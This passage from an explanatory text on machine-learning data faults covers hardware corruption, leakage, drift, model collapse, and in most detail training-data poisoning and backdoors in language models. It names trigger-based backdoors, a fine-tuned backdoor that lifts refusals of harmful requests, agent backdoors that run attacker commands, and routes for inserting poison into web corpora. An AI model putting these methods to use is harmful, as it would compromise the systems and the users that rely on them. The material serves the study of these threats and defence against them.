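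A real event can set off the same alarm as a fault. If an armoured unit moves into an area, the share of tanks in the data rises even though the data are correct. Teams that receive many such false alarms are likely to start ignoring alerts, so later work has tried to make them more precise. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method tested at one large technology company. Its precision, the share of alerts that point to a real problem, was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier baseline. Precision does not measure how many faults a method misses.

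### Silent hardware errors

Checks on the data cannot detect arithmetic errors made during training. *Silent data corruption* occurs when a chip computes a wrong result and neither the hardware nor the software reports an error. Error-correcting codes protect memory by storing extra bits with each value, but they do not cover computation.

The harm an error does depends on which bit it changes. Language models usually train in bfloat16, a format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (a power of two) and seven for the remaining digits. If a value is about 0.001, flipping its lowest exponent bit halves it, flipping the fourth-lowest multiplies it by 256, and flipping the highest multiplies it by $2^{128}$, to roughly $3\times10^{35}$. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped bits inside a graphics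 processor (GPU) while it trained a small language model, and only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the model's loss.

*Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) estimates that about one in every 1,000 chips in Google's fleet causes silent errors after passing the manufacturer's tests. If the same rate held for the processors in a training cluster, a cluster of 10,000 would contain about ten faulty ones.

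ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has measured the errors during its own training runs. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built for this. Training already performs some computations twice to save memory, so the detector compares short fingerprints of the two results, which should match bit for bit. For matrix multiplications it uses a checksum, testing whether $(AB)\mathbf 1$ equals $A(B\mathbf 1)$ apart from rounding, where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The right-hand side takes much less computation. When a checksum looks wrong, the system repeats the computation when the processor would otherwise be idle.

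In 35 million GPU-hours, ByteDance's detector found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%. Only three of the incidents had caused a visible training failure. The average rate was one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. Google estimated one every week or two when training its Gemini models, and Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to the same cause. Meta counted only errors that stopped the run, so its full number was probably higher. ByteDance's rate fell as engineers removed the faulty GPUs, from 13 incidents in the first half of the period to 5 in the second.

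Testing beforehand misses most such GPUs. When Lei and colleagues repeated one small training job 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, only one run went wrong. The manufacturer's diagnostic tests, which take hours, caught two of eight faulty machines. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced when faults appeared in 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance. A quarter showed up in tests before deployment, while 40% appeared about a year into service, which suggests ageing.

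Engineers who see a symptom tend to blame the software first. Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which engineers started ten runs from the same saved model. The loss jumped at different steps in at least six of them, and some of the others went smoothly. A bug in the code would normally have caused the jump at the same step in every run. In such cases, engineers often spend days or weeks searching for the supposed bug.

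The effect on the trained model is less predictable. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and trained identical models on them and on healthy machines. In pretraining, the loss was almost the same on both, though the parameters gradually diverged. After fine-tuning, most of the models from faulty machines did as well as the others, and their answers differed no more than if the training data had been shuffled differently. But on one faulty machine the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the resulting model scored zero on a reading-comprehension test on which the matching model from a healthy machine scored 90.8%.

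Experiments with artificial faults have given different results about which errors last. Altenbernd and colleagues found that errors in the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, mostly faded, and that the damage came from the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found an important exception. Errors in the forward pass's "queries" and "keys", the numbers that decide which words the model attends to, barely changed the loss at the time but led to the largest deviations at the end of training. The difference may be because Xia and colleagues corrupted 100,000 values at a time, far more than one faulty instruction would. Hukerikar, Saxena and colleagues (2026) simulated GPU faults in 7,664 training runs and found that training withstands infrequent ones.

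The usual defence is to repeat a suspicious step and compare the results. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google replayed about 0.25% of training steps and found corruption in 6% of those replays, or about 15 confirmed cases per 100,000 steps. Most of the replays were unnecessary, but each takes little compute, and the system can identify a faulty chip within minutes. However, a replay starts only when some measurement looks odd. An error in the queries or keys could go unnoticed, so Xia and colleagues propose computing those values twice at every step. Together with their other safeguards, this slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%.

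### Leakage from the test into training

*Leakage* makes a model look better than it is, whereas all the faults so far make it worse. It occurs when a model gets information in training or testing that it will not have in use, as with the near-duplicate views in ATRNet-STAR.

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected reviews in which researchers had found leakage in their own fields. The reviews covered 17 fields and 294 affected papers. These known cases don't show how common leakage is, because nobody had checked a random sample of papers.

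"Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science" sorts cases of data leakage into eight types. In some studies there was no separate test set, or the same record appeared in both the training and test sets. In others, researchers used the whole dataset to choose features before dividing it. A feature can also stand in for the answer, as when a model "predicts" high blood pressure from a prescription for blood-pressure drugs. Models meant to forecast events are sometimes trained on data from after the test period.

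Kapoor and Narayanan's own case study concerns the prediction of civil wars. Published papers had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. One paper had filled in missing values, a routine cleaning step, in the training and test data together, so information could pass between the two. A reader would have had to go through the code to find this leak. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors in the papers, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better than logistic regression.

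Language models train on so much data that test questions get in unnoticed. Researchers call this form of leakage *contamination*, and OpenAI found it with SWE-bench Verified. One way to measure its effect is to test models on newly written questions. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues wrote about 1,200 problems to match a popular public set. Some families of models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on the public ones, though the leading models of the time showed little drop.

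Another way to detect leakage is to check whether a model can reproduce the test questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Mingqi Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the first 60% of each question in the MATH-500 benchmark. The model completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. It did so for none of the questions in a set published after its release.

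Several groups had reported that Qwen models improved on MATH-500 after further training that rewarded answers at random, which made the quality of the reward seem unimportant. When Wu and colleagues repeated the training with newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. The training with random rewards had probably helped the models recall MATH-500 answers they had already seen.

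Deleting exact copies of test questions from a training corpus helps, but it misses paraphrases and translations. Questions written after a model was trained are safer until they enter a later model's corpus.

### Drift when the truth arrives late

Even with a clean pipeline and an honest test, a model can lose accuracy as the world changes. Write $x$ for the picture and $y$ for the true vehicle type. Drift can take several forms:

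- The pictures change, for instance when snow covers the ground. The distribution $p(x)$ is different, though a tank is still a tank.
- The mix of vehicles changes, for instance when an armoured unit arrives. The distribution $p(y)$ is different.
- The right answer for the same picture changes, for instance when an army starts to mount missiles inside ordinary cargo trucks. Here $p(y\mid x)$ is different.

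If the converted trucks look the same as the others, a test on the input pictures will not detect the change. Stored facts can become outdated in the same way, including the military target records discussed in a later section.

If true labels arrive a week late, engineers can track accuracy with a week's delay. An intelligence service may never learn what a vehicle in a satellite image was, so it has to monitor the model's inputs and outputs instead. The distribution test for training data also works here, applied either to the features of incoming images or to the share of images the model assigns to each class.

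With one strong assumption the outputs can even reveal the new mix of vehicles. Suppose that on its original test the classifier answered "tank" for 90% of tanks and 10% of trucks, and that it now answers "tank" for 34% of all vehicles. If each type of vehicle still looks as it did, the true share of tanks $s$ satisfies

$$0.9\,s + 0.1\,(1-s) = 0.34,$$

which gives $s = 0.30$. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) developed this method for any number of classes in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*.

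Now suppose instead that only 10% of the vehicles are tanks, but truck drivers have begun to use camouflage nets, and the model now calls 27.8% of trucks tanks. The share of "tank" answers is $0.9\times0.1 + 0.278\times0.9$, which is also 0.34. But only 26% of the vehicles that the model calls tanks are tanks, compared with 79% in the first situation. An analyst who saw only the counts could not tell which situation applied. A test on the pictures themselves might detect the nets, but it cannot measure how many answers have become wrong. Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove more generally that no method can estimate accuracy on new, unlabelled data without assumptions about how the data changed.

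A network can be confidently wrong about pictures unlike those it learned from, so its confidence is not a reliable check. A small number of true labels helps far more. If experts examined a random 50 of the "tank" answers, they could easily tell whether 79% or 26% were correct. The sample must be random, because analysts who check only the answers they already doubt will miss mistakes that look plausible. Finding missed tanks requires a separate sample of the "truck" answers.

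### Training on the output of earlier models

Part of the change in incoming data comes from models themselves, as language models write web text and analysts approve model-generated labels.

A very small model shows what repetition can do. Take a normal distribution, draw $n$ numbers from it, compute their mean and variance, and use these to define the next distribution. Then draw $n$ numbers from that one, and so on. The variance here is the average squared distance from the mean of the sample. Since the sample's mean always lies closer to its own numbers than the true mean does, each round multiplies the expected variance by $(n-1)/n$. With $n = 100$, the expected variance after 100 rounds is

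$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

of the original.

The median run keeps only about 13% of its original variance, which is less than the average because a few runs in which the variance happens to grow pull the average up. Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$, as statisticians often do, would hold the average steady, but the median run's variance would still shrink to about 36%.

Rare categories can disappear in a single round of sampling. If a vehicle type makes up 1% of the data, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. A model that reproduces the frequencies in that sample will never generate the type, and neither will any later model trained only on its output.

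Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found similar behaviour in a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it generate a similar dataset, fine-tuned the next version on that, and so on. Later versions increasingly produced text to which earlier ones gave a high probability, along with errors of their own. By the ninth generation, a passage about church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers repeated the experiment but kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, quality fell much less.

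Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that discarding old data each generation is unrealistic, because new web pages appear beside old ones. They trained language models on short children's stories, and other kinds of model on molecules and photographs of faces. Errors grew when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but stayed roughly level when the output was added to a pool that still held the original data. For linear regression, they also proved that the error due to noise grows in proportion to the number of generations if data is replaced, but never exceeds $\pi^2/6$ (about 1.64) times its first value if data accumulates.

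The normal distribution behaves the same way. If every round adds 100 new numbers to the pool and fits the distribution to the whole pool, round $k$ multiplies the expected variance by $1 - 1/(100k^2)$. The losses shrink so quickly that more than 98% of the variance remains after any number of rounds, compared with 37% after 100 rounds in which new numbers replace the old ones.

Later work has looked at cases between the two. A developer with a fixed budget cannot train on an ever-growing pool, so Kazdan and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, let the pool grow but trained each generation on a fixed-size sample from it. Quality declined slowly instead of collapsing. Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, applied a stricter standard by asking whether more data still improves the model. In their analysis of regression, if even a small constant share of the data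 is lower-quality synthetic data, adding more data eventually stops helping. The two findings are compatible because an error can stay bounded without falling.

Machine-generated data are not harmful in themselves. Google trained the smaller Gemini 2.5 models to imitate a larger one's predictions and reports a significant gain in quality. This was a single round of training on a stronger model's output, under the developer's control. The collapse experiments ran many rounds without fresh information, and the reassuring results depend on keeping the original data. An organisation that has not recorded which labels came from people cannot be sure that it has kept the originals. Keeping them also doesn't remove false statements, and each round can add more copies of a mistake, such as the "tank" labels on netted trucks.

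### Why the faults surface late

Sambasivan and colleagues (2021), in *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, interviewed 53 people who built AI systems in India, the United States, and East and West Africa, in fields such as medicine, farming and credit. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one *data cascade*, a problem in the data that causes further trouble downstream, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. These are recollections from a small group in demanding fields, so the percentages may not apply to software teams in general.

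The most common cause, which affected 54.7%, was the difference between clean training data and conditions in the physical world. Teams trained models on clean images, but the live systems received images with dust, shadows or fingerprints, or from a camera that had moved. The test data came from the same clean collection, so the problems first appeared after deployment.

The way the work was organised made the delay longer. Developers could readily measure a model's accuracy but had few measures of the data's quality, and employers and journals rewarded work on models more than work on data. The people who collected the data, such as health workers and farmers, often had no training in what the system needed and collected it on top of their usual duties. Some developers knew too little about medicine or farming to recognise an implausible value, and when a dataset changed hands without documentation,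 its new owners had to guess what the columns meant. By the time the trouble was visible, developers might have to collect the data again or abandon the project.

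## Deliberate poisoning of training data

An attacker can choose errors for their effect on the model, whereas accidental errors from tired labellers or software bugs are untargeted. The attacker can also avoid the kinds of error that a schema check or a reviewer would catch.

### The attacker's problem

Let $D$ be the clean training data and $P$ the examples that the attacker adds. The developer trains on both together and gets the parameters $\hat\theta(D\cup P)$. Let $J(\theta)$ measure how well a model with parameters $\theta$ serves the attacker. An attacker who can add at most $m$ examples wants to solve

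$$\max_{|P|\le m} J\big(\hat\theta(D\cup P)\big).$$

The developer still minimises the average loss. The attacker needs only to supply some of the training data, without touching the training program. An attacker who alters existing examples faces the same problem, except that up to $m$ of the examples in $D$ itself change.

*TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter for poisoned data, also requires that, for an attack to count as successful, $J$ must be at least a set amount higher than for a model trained on the clean data alone with the same random choices. The comparison matters because models trained on clean data also make mistakes. The share of poison in the training data is $\varepsilon = |P|/(|D|+|P|)$. Much of the research since 2025 has been about whether an attacker's success depends on $m$ or on $\varepsilon$.

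Nobody can solve the problem exactly for a large model, because testing each candidate for $P$ would require training the model again. An outsider also seldom knows $D$. In most of the experiments below, the attackers instead write examples of the behaviour they want and rely on the model to generalise from them.

### Degradation, targeted errors and backdoors

The choice of $J$ determines the type of attack.

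| Aim | What $J$ rewards | Example with the vehicle classifier | Effect on an ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| General degradation | Errors on all inputs | The model gets worse at every class | A lower score |
| Targeted error | A wrong answer on chosen inputs | The model calls one type of missile launcher a cargo truck | Small, unless the test has many such launchers |
| Backdoor | A chosen behaviour when the trigger is present, and normal behaviour otherwise | The model calls any vehicle with a certain painted mark a truck | None, unless the mark appears in the test |

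For a backdoor, one could write

$$J(\theta)=\Pr[\text{chosen behaviour}\mid\text{trigger}]-\lambda\,\Pr[\text{chosen behaviour}\mid\text{no trigger}],$$

where a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on secrecy.

The three aims require different kinds of access. General degradation requires poisoning a sizeable share of the data, so it suits an insider or a major supplier. A targeted error can require much less, and the attacker can then wait for the chosen inputs to turn up. A backdoor may need very few poisoned examples, but the trigger must later appear in the finished model's input, whether the attacker puts it there or it occurs naturally. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that research has mostly assumed an outsider who controls 5% of the training data or less. A malicious company that builds the model can poison as much of the data as it likes, and a defence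 that works at 5% may fail against it.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied general degradation in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. In the simplest case, the harm grows with the square of $\varepsilon$, the share of the data that is poisoned. For a model with one parameter, a clean loss of $\theta^2$ and a poison loss of $(\theta-1)^2$, the mixture $(1-\varepsilon)\theta^2+\varepsilon(\theta-1)^2$ is lowest at $\theta=\varepsilon$, where the clean loss is $\varepsilon^2$. Poisoning 1% of the data therefore raises the clean loss from 0 to 0.0001, and poisoning 10% raises it to 0.01. Halder and colleagues prove that smooth losses with a well-defined optimum generally behave this way when the poisoned share is small.

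In the language models they trained, the damage instead grew roughly as $\varepsilon^a$, where the exponent $a$ was not a whole number and changed with the model's size and the length of training. They offer a possible explanation based on a regression problem in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information, with a number $q$ describing how rare the extremes are. When the model has about as many parameters as there are examples, the exponent is $q/(q+2)$, and when examples are plentiful it is $2-2/q$. For $q=4$ these are 0.67 and 1.5. Ignoring constants, 1% of poison would then do damage of about 0.046 or 0.001, far more than the 0.0001 of the simple case. A small share of bad data may therefore do greater general harm than smooth theory predicts, but adding clean data dilutes it in every case.

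In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) used poisoned data to produce a targeted error in two language models. They fine-tuned the models to classify computer-security alerts as malicious or benign, using 1,000 invented alerts, 850 of them benign, plus 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice that were labelled "benign". In a separate test, both models dismissed every malicious alert from Alice.

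The result is weaker than it looks. Versions of the two models trained only on the clean alerts already dismissed 20% and 71% of Alice's malicious alerts, so the poison accounts for at most 29 percentage points of the second model's dismissals. Both poisoned models had an overall accuracy of 82.7%, but a program that labelled every alert benign would have scored about 85%. Karlsen and Eilertsen do not report how often the models dismissed malicious alerts from other users, and the poison may have made them dismiss more alerts from everyone. Their practical point still holds, because the untuned models scored about 18%, and a security team that compared only overall accuracy would have adopted the poisoned version.

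False medical claims are a more serious case. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*, replaced a very small part of a training corpus with medical misinformation. The resulting models made more harmful statements, yet scored about as well as clean models on the usual medical tests. A program caught much of the harmful content by comparing the medical relationships stated in an answer, such as a drug treating a disease, with a database of established ones. This method requires a trusted reference, which exists for common drugs but is usually unavailable to an analyst who wants to know where a new missile unit is based.

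### A backdoor from 250 documents

Earlier experiments on pretraining assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. In a corpus of 260 billion *tokens* (the words or fragments of words that language models process), that share is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents at the average length of the poisoned documents described below. Larger models seemed harder to poison because they train on more text, so the attacker would need more documents to reach the same share.

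Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the AI company Anthropic and two universities. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the data. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

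The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the phrase and then random tokens. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions.

They measured it by *perplexity*. If a text has $T$ tokens and $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to the $t$-th token after reading the earlier ones, then

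$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Big).$$

A perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers took 300 test passages, had each model continue them with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. A rise of more than 50 meant that the text was visibly damaged.

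The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250. The last column below gives approximate values from the charts in Anthropic's account of the experiment.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of the tokens | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
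| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but its backdoor was no weaker. The smallest model learned the behaviour later and less strongly than the others. In the two largest models, the backdoor had no effect until they had been trained on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, after which the effect rose steeply. Runs with 500 poisoned documents therefore reached that point earlier in training, and runs with 100 ended before reaching it.

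The calculation with the 100 truck pictures suggests why clean text does not dilute such a backdoor. Training moves a model towards the frequencies in its data. The trigger phrase occurs only in poisoned documents, so gibberish follows it 100% of the time, however large the rest of the corpus is. This explains which frequency the model moves towards, but not how many examples it needs to reach it. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

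A false fact is harder to implant when other training documents state the truth. If 10,000 documents give a missile's real range and 250 give a false one, the false figure makes up 2.4% of the mentions. *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of how deeply models absorb invented facts, found that implanting one usually took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and more if the fact was implausible. The researchers used these documents for fine-tuning and controlled the data. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to a behaviour that nothing in the clean data contradicts.

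Souly and colleagues also tried a subtler backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. To save computing power, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and the success rate again followed the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. When many of these examples fell into the same training step, the model needed more of them in total, perhaps because it needs a certain number of separate steps to learn the behaviour. Phrases that looked similar to the trigger mostly failed to set off the backdoor.

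### Fine-tuning, and the training that follows

In fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues planted a more harmful behaviour. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on harmless requests with helpful answers, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests containing a trigger with compliant answers. The amount of clean data ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and had little effect on the outcome. Their fitted formula for the success rate, with $n$ training examples of which $b$ are poisoned, is

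$$\text{success}\approx 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\,b}} .$$

By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples when $n$ is 1,000 and about 34 when $n$ is 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas would fit the same results.

The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The German backdoor's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, mattered more than the amount of clean data. Raising it from the lowest to the highest setting cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

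Clean training afterwards weakened the backdoors by very different amounts. In Pythia, the German backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining. In the Llama experiments, a long run of clean fine-tuning after the poisoned examples brought the success rate close to zero. Training on German questions with English answers worked fastest. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples were enough to cut the success rate to below 30%, and similar training almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. But those examples targeted the behaviour that the researchers had planted. A developer who did not know what the backdoor did would have to include the right examples by luck, or train on a very wide range of behaviour.

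The largest models in the experiments had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models. The pretraining backdoors made models output gibberish or German, which are simple, low-stakes behaviours. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate an attack that lasts through realistic later training.

### Harder behaviours

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found over 161 fine-tuning runs that whether a backdoor took hold in a software agent depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. In at least one attack, Phantom Transfer, the share mattered instead of the number.

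Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned pretraining could make an agent run an attacker's command on a user's computer. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents with clean data in several stages. When 0.1% of the corpus was poison and the trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's request, the largest agent ran the command on 92.7% of test prompts, and the smaller ones on 51.9% and 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string hidden in an unrelated task, the largest agent ran the command on 10.5% of prompts. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests.

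A prompt counted as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 92.7% success rate would correspond to a chance of about 8% per attempt. This generous measure is partly justified because an agent in daily use might meet the trigger many times.

With much less poison, the attack barely worked. At 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus, the rare string set off the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% for a matching run at the full dose. Souly and colleagues used a tenth as many documents, but theirs were longer, so the total amount of poison was similar, at 420,000 tokens against about 500,000 here. That amount reliably produced gibberish in the earlier experiment but rarely produced this more complex action. Each low-dose result comes from a single run, and a run with 20 times as much poison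 scored lower, at 0.8%, so the exact figures are unreliable. Every model also trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the corpus.

The backdoor survived later training, which is perhaps the more important finding. With the ordinary-text trigger, the largest model's figure was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training (in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer) and 92.7% at the end. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a different backdoor did not survive. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples in fine-tuning made models comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, but clean preference training then stopped this.

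Both groups took their preference data from the same public collection of harmless and harmful answers in conversation. The second backdoor corrupted that behaviour, whereas the first concerned computer commands. Clean training may remove a backdoor mainly when the training covers the same behaviour, which would fit with the German experiment, though the two studies also planted their backdoors at different stages.

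In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report a result that doesn't fit this explanation so well. They planted a preference for one brand over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model favoured the chosen brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After clean fine-tuning on unrelated chat and safety examples, the difference fell to 2.6 points. The largest model kept less than 15% of the effect, while the smallest kept about 40%. Hu and colleagues, however, found that larger models were more vulnerable at the end of training, so it isn't yet clear whether larger models are more vulnerable in general.

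### Getting documents into the corpus

All of this assumes that the poisoned data reaches the training set. Anthropic argues that this step has always limited attackers more than the number of examples has. It notes that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of a single web page could simply make the page longer.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) described two weaknesses in the way people collected web data. One affected some large datasets that were only lists of web addresses, whose contents each user downloaded separately. An attacker could buy an expired domain on the list and serve new material to everyone who downloaded the dataset later. A model would then learn from material different from what the list's compiler had checked. If the list also included a hash of each original file, users could detect the swap, but the hashes would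 also flag many harmless changes.

The other weakness was in Wikipedia, which many developers take from periodic copies of the whole site. Volunteers usually remove a malicious edit quickly, but an edit made shortly before the copying stays in that copy. According to Souly and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker might alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way. Wikipedia is a tiny part of a modern corpus, making up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open collection for training language models, according to Graf and colleagues. Even a source this small is worth protecting if a few hundred documents can be enough to poison a model, though the attack looked marginal when researchers thought in percentages.

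Graf and colleagues looked at the rest of the web, and in particular at comments that strangers can leave on other people's pages. They estimated the chance that a planted comment would end up in a training corpus as a product of three steps:

$$\underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page takes comments}}\times\underbrace{0.719}_{\text{text extraction keeps it}}\times\underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes the filters}}\approx 0.0013 .$$

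At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. They also note that 0.13% of a web crawl is more than Wikipedia's share, but an attacker would have to post on every suitable page in the crawl to reach that proportion.

The first factor in the estimate is uncertain. Graf and colleagues looked for signs of comment software in 181,857 stored pages but, to avoid doing harm, tested posting only on their own copies of websites. Moderators and spam filters on real sites would stop some of the comments. The last factor comes from one set of open filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones. Graf and colleagues used the same method to rule out automatic advertisements as another route, because the crawler does not store their text.

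Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In a test by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of planted false claims. Rewriting would probably have removed the documents that worked so reliably in the 250-document experiment.

### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison data openly, to punish AI companies for taking creative work or to discourage them from doing so. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes campaigners who want to flood the web with misleading machine-written text, and others who discuss uploading corrupted information in the hope that future models will be trained on it. Artists use a program called Nightshade to make small changes to their pictures before posting them. The pictures look almost the same to a person but are harder for an AI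 system to learn from.

Flooding the web with nonsense is meant to degrade models generally, so its effect depends on how much of the training corpus is nonsense. Suppose 1,000 campaigners each publish ten pages of 1,000 tokens, and every page gets through the filters. That is 10 million tokens, or 0.004% of the text on which the 13-billion-parameter model trained. If the campaigners each write their own nonsense, the errors will also be scattered, which is the kind that does least harm in training. Nightshade has a better chance in principle because it alters pictures of particular things, and there may be few clean pictures of an unusual subject or in a single artist's style to offset the altered ones.

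TechRadar does not name any commercial model that the campaigns have damaged, and notes that the large companies filter and review their data. It suggests that the danger is greater for the specialised systems used by hospitals, banks and government agencies, which are often trained on narrower datasets with fewer checks. A protester cannot control which of these systems is trained on the material.

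### Attacks on systems in use

The researchers ran all the language model experiments described here on their own models. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service, but this changed only their private copy of GPT-3.5-turbo. They showed that the service would train a backdoor into a customer's model, but not that an outsider could corrupt the model that everyone uses.

The better-documented attacks on working systems are older and concern programs that learn from their users. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, wrote in 2018 that spammers regularly tried to mislead Gmail's spam filter by reporting large amounts of spam as legitimate mail. This is poisoning because the reports serve as labels for training. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within about a day of its release, after users had got it to post abuse. Some of its worst posts only repeated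 what users had told it to say, which involves no learning, although Tay is often cited as a case of poisoning. False web pages that a chatbot reads while answering a question are also a separate problem, because reading them does not train the chatbot.

The shortage of confirmed cases among language models is weak evidence that none exist. Hu and colleagues found that a backdoored model can score as well as a clean one on standard tests, and a company that discovered poison in its corpus would have little reason to announce it. Attempts to poison a spam filter are easier to notice because the operator can see and count the false reports as they arrive.

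## False material read at the time of use: web pages, document stores and sensors

A model trained on sound data can still give a false answer if it reads something false. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, recall that Google's search summaries once suggested putting glue on pizza because of unreliable text on the web. Unlike with poisoned training data, an operator can fix the problem without retraining the model, by deleting the bad page once someone notices it.

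### From question to answer

*Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) combines retrieval with a language model. Suppose an analyst asks where the 12th Missile Brigade, an invented unit, is based.

1. **Index.** Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts the documents into passages, often of about 100 words. A neural network called an encoder turns each passage $T_i$ into a list of numbers, $f_T(T_i)$. Anyone who can edit a wiki page, publish a website or upload a file to a shared folder may be able to get a false passage into the index.
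2. **Query.** An encoder turns the question $Q$ into a list of numbers $f_Q(Q)$ of the same length.
3. **Ranking.** The system scores every passage by its similarity to the question and keeps the best $k$, typically five or ten.
4. **Reading.** A program pastes these passages into the model's input beside the question.
5. **Answer.** The model writes an answer based on that text.

The score in step 3 is often the dot product of the two lists:

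$$s(Q,T_i)=f_Q(Q)\cdot f_T(T_i).$$

Like the training formula, the retrieval score has no term for truth. If each text is represented by only two numbers and the question is $(1, 0)$, an honest report on the brigade at $(0.8, 0.6)$ scores 0.8. A false passage that begins by repeating the question might be at $(0.96, 0.28)$ and score 0.96. The system keeps only $k$ passages, so each false one it selects displaces an honest one. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) treats this loss of evidence as a failure in its own right, because it happens before the model reads anything.

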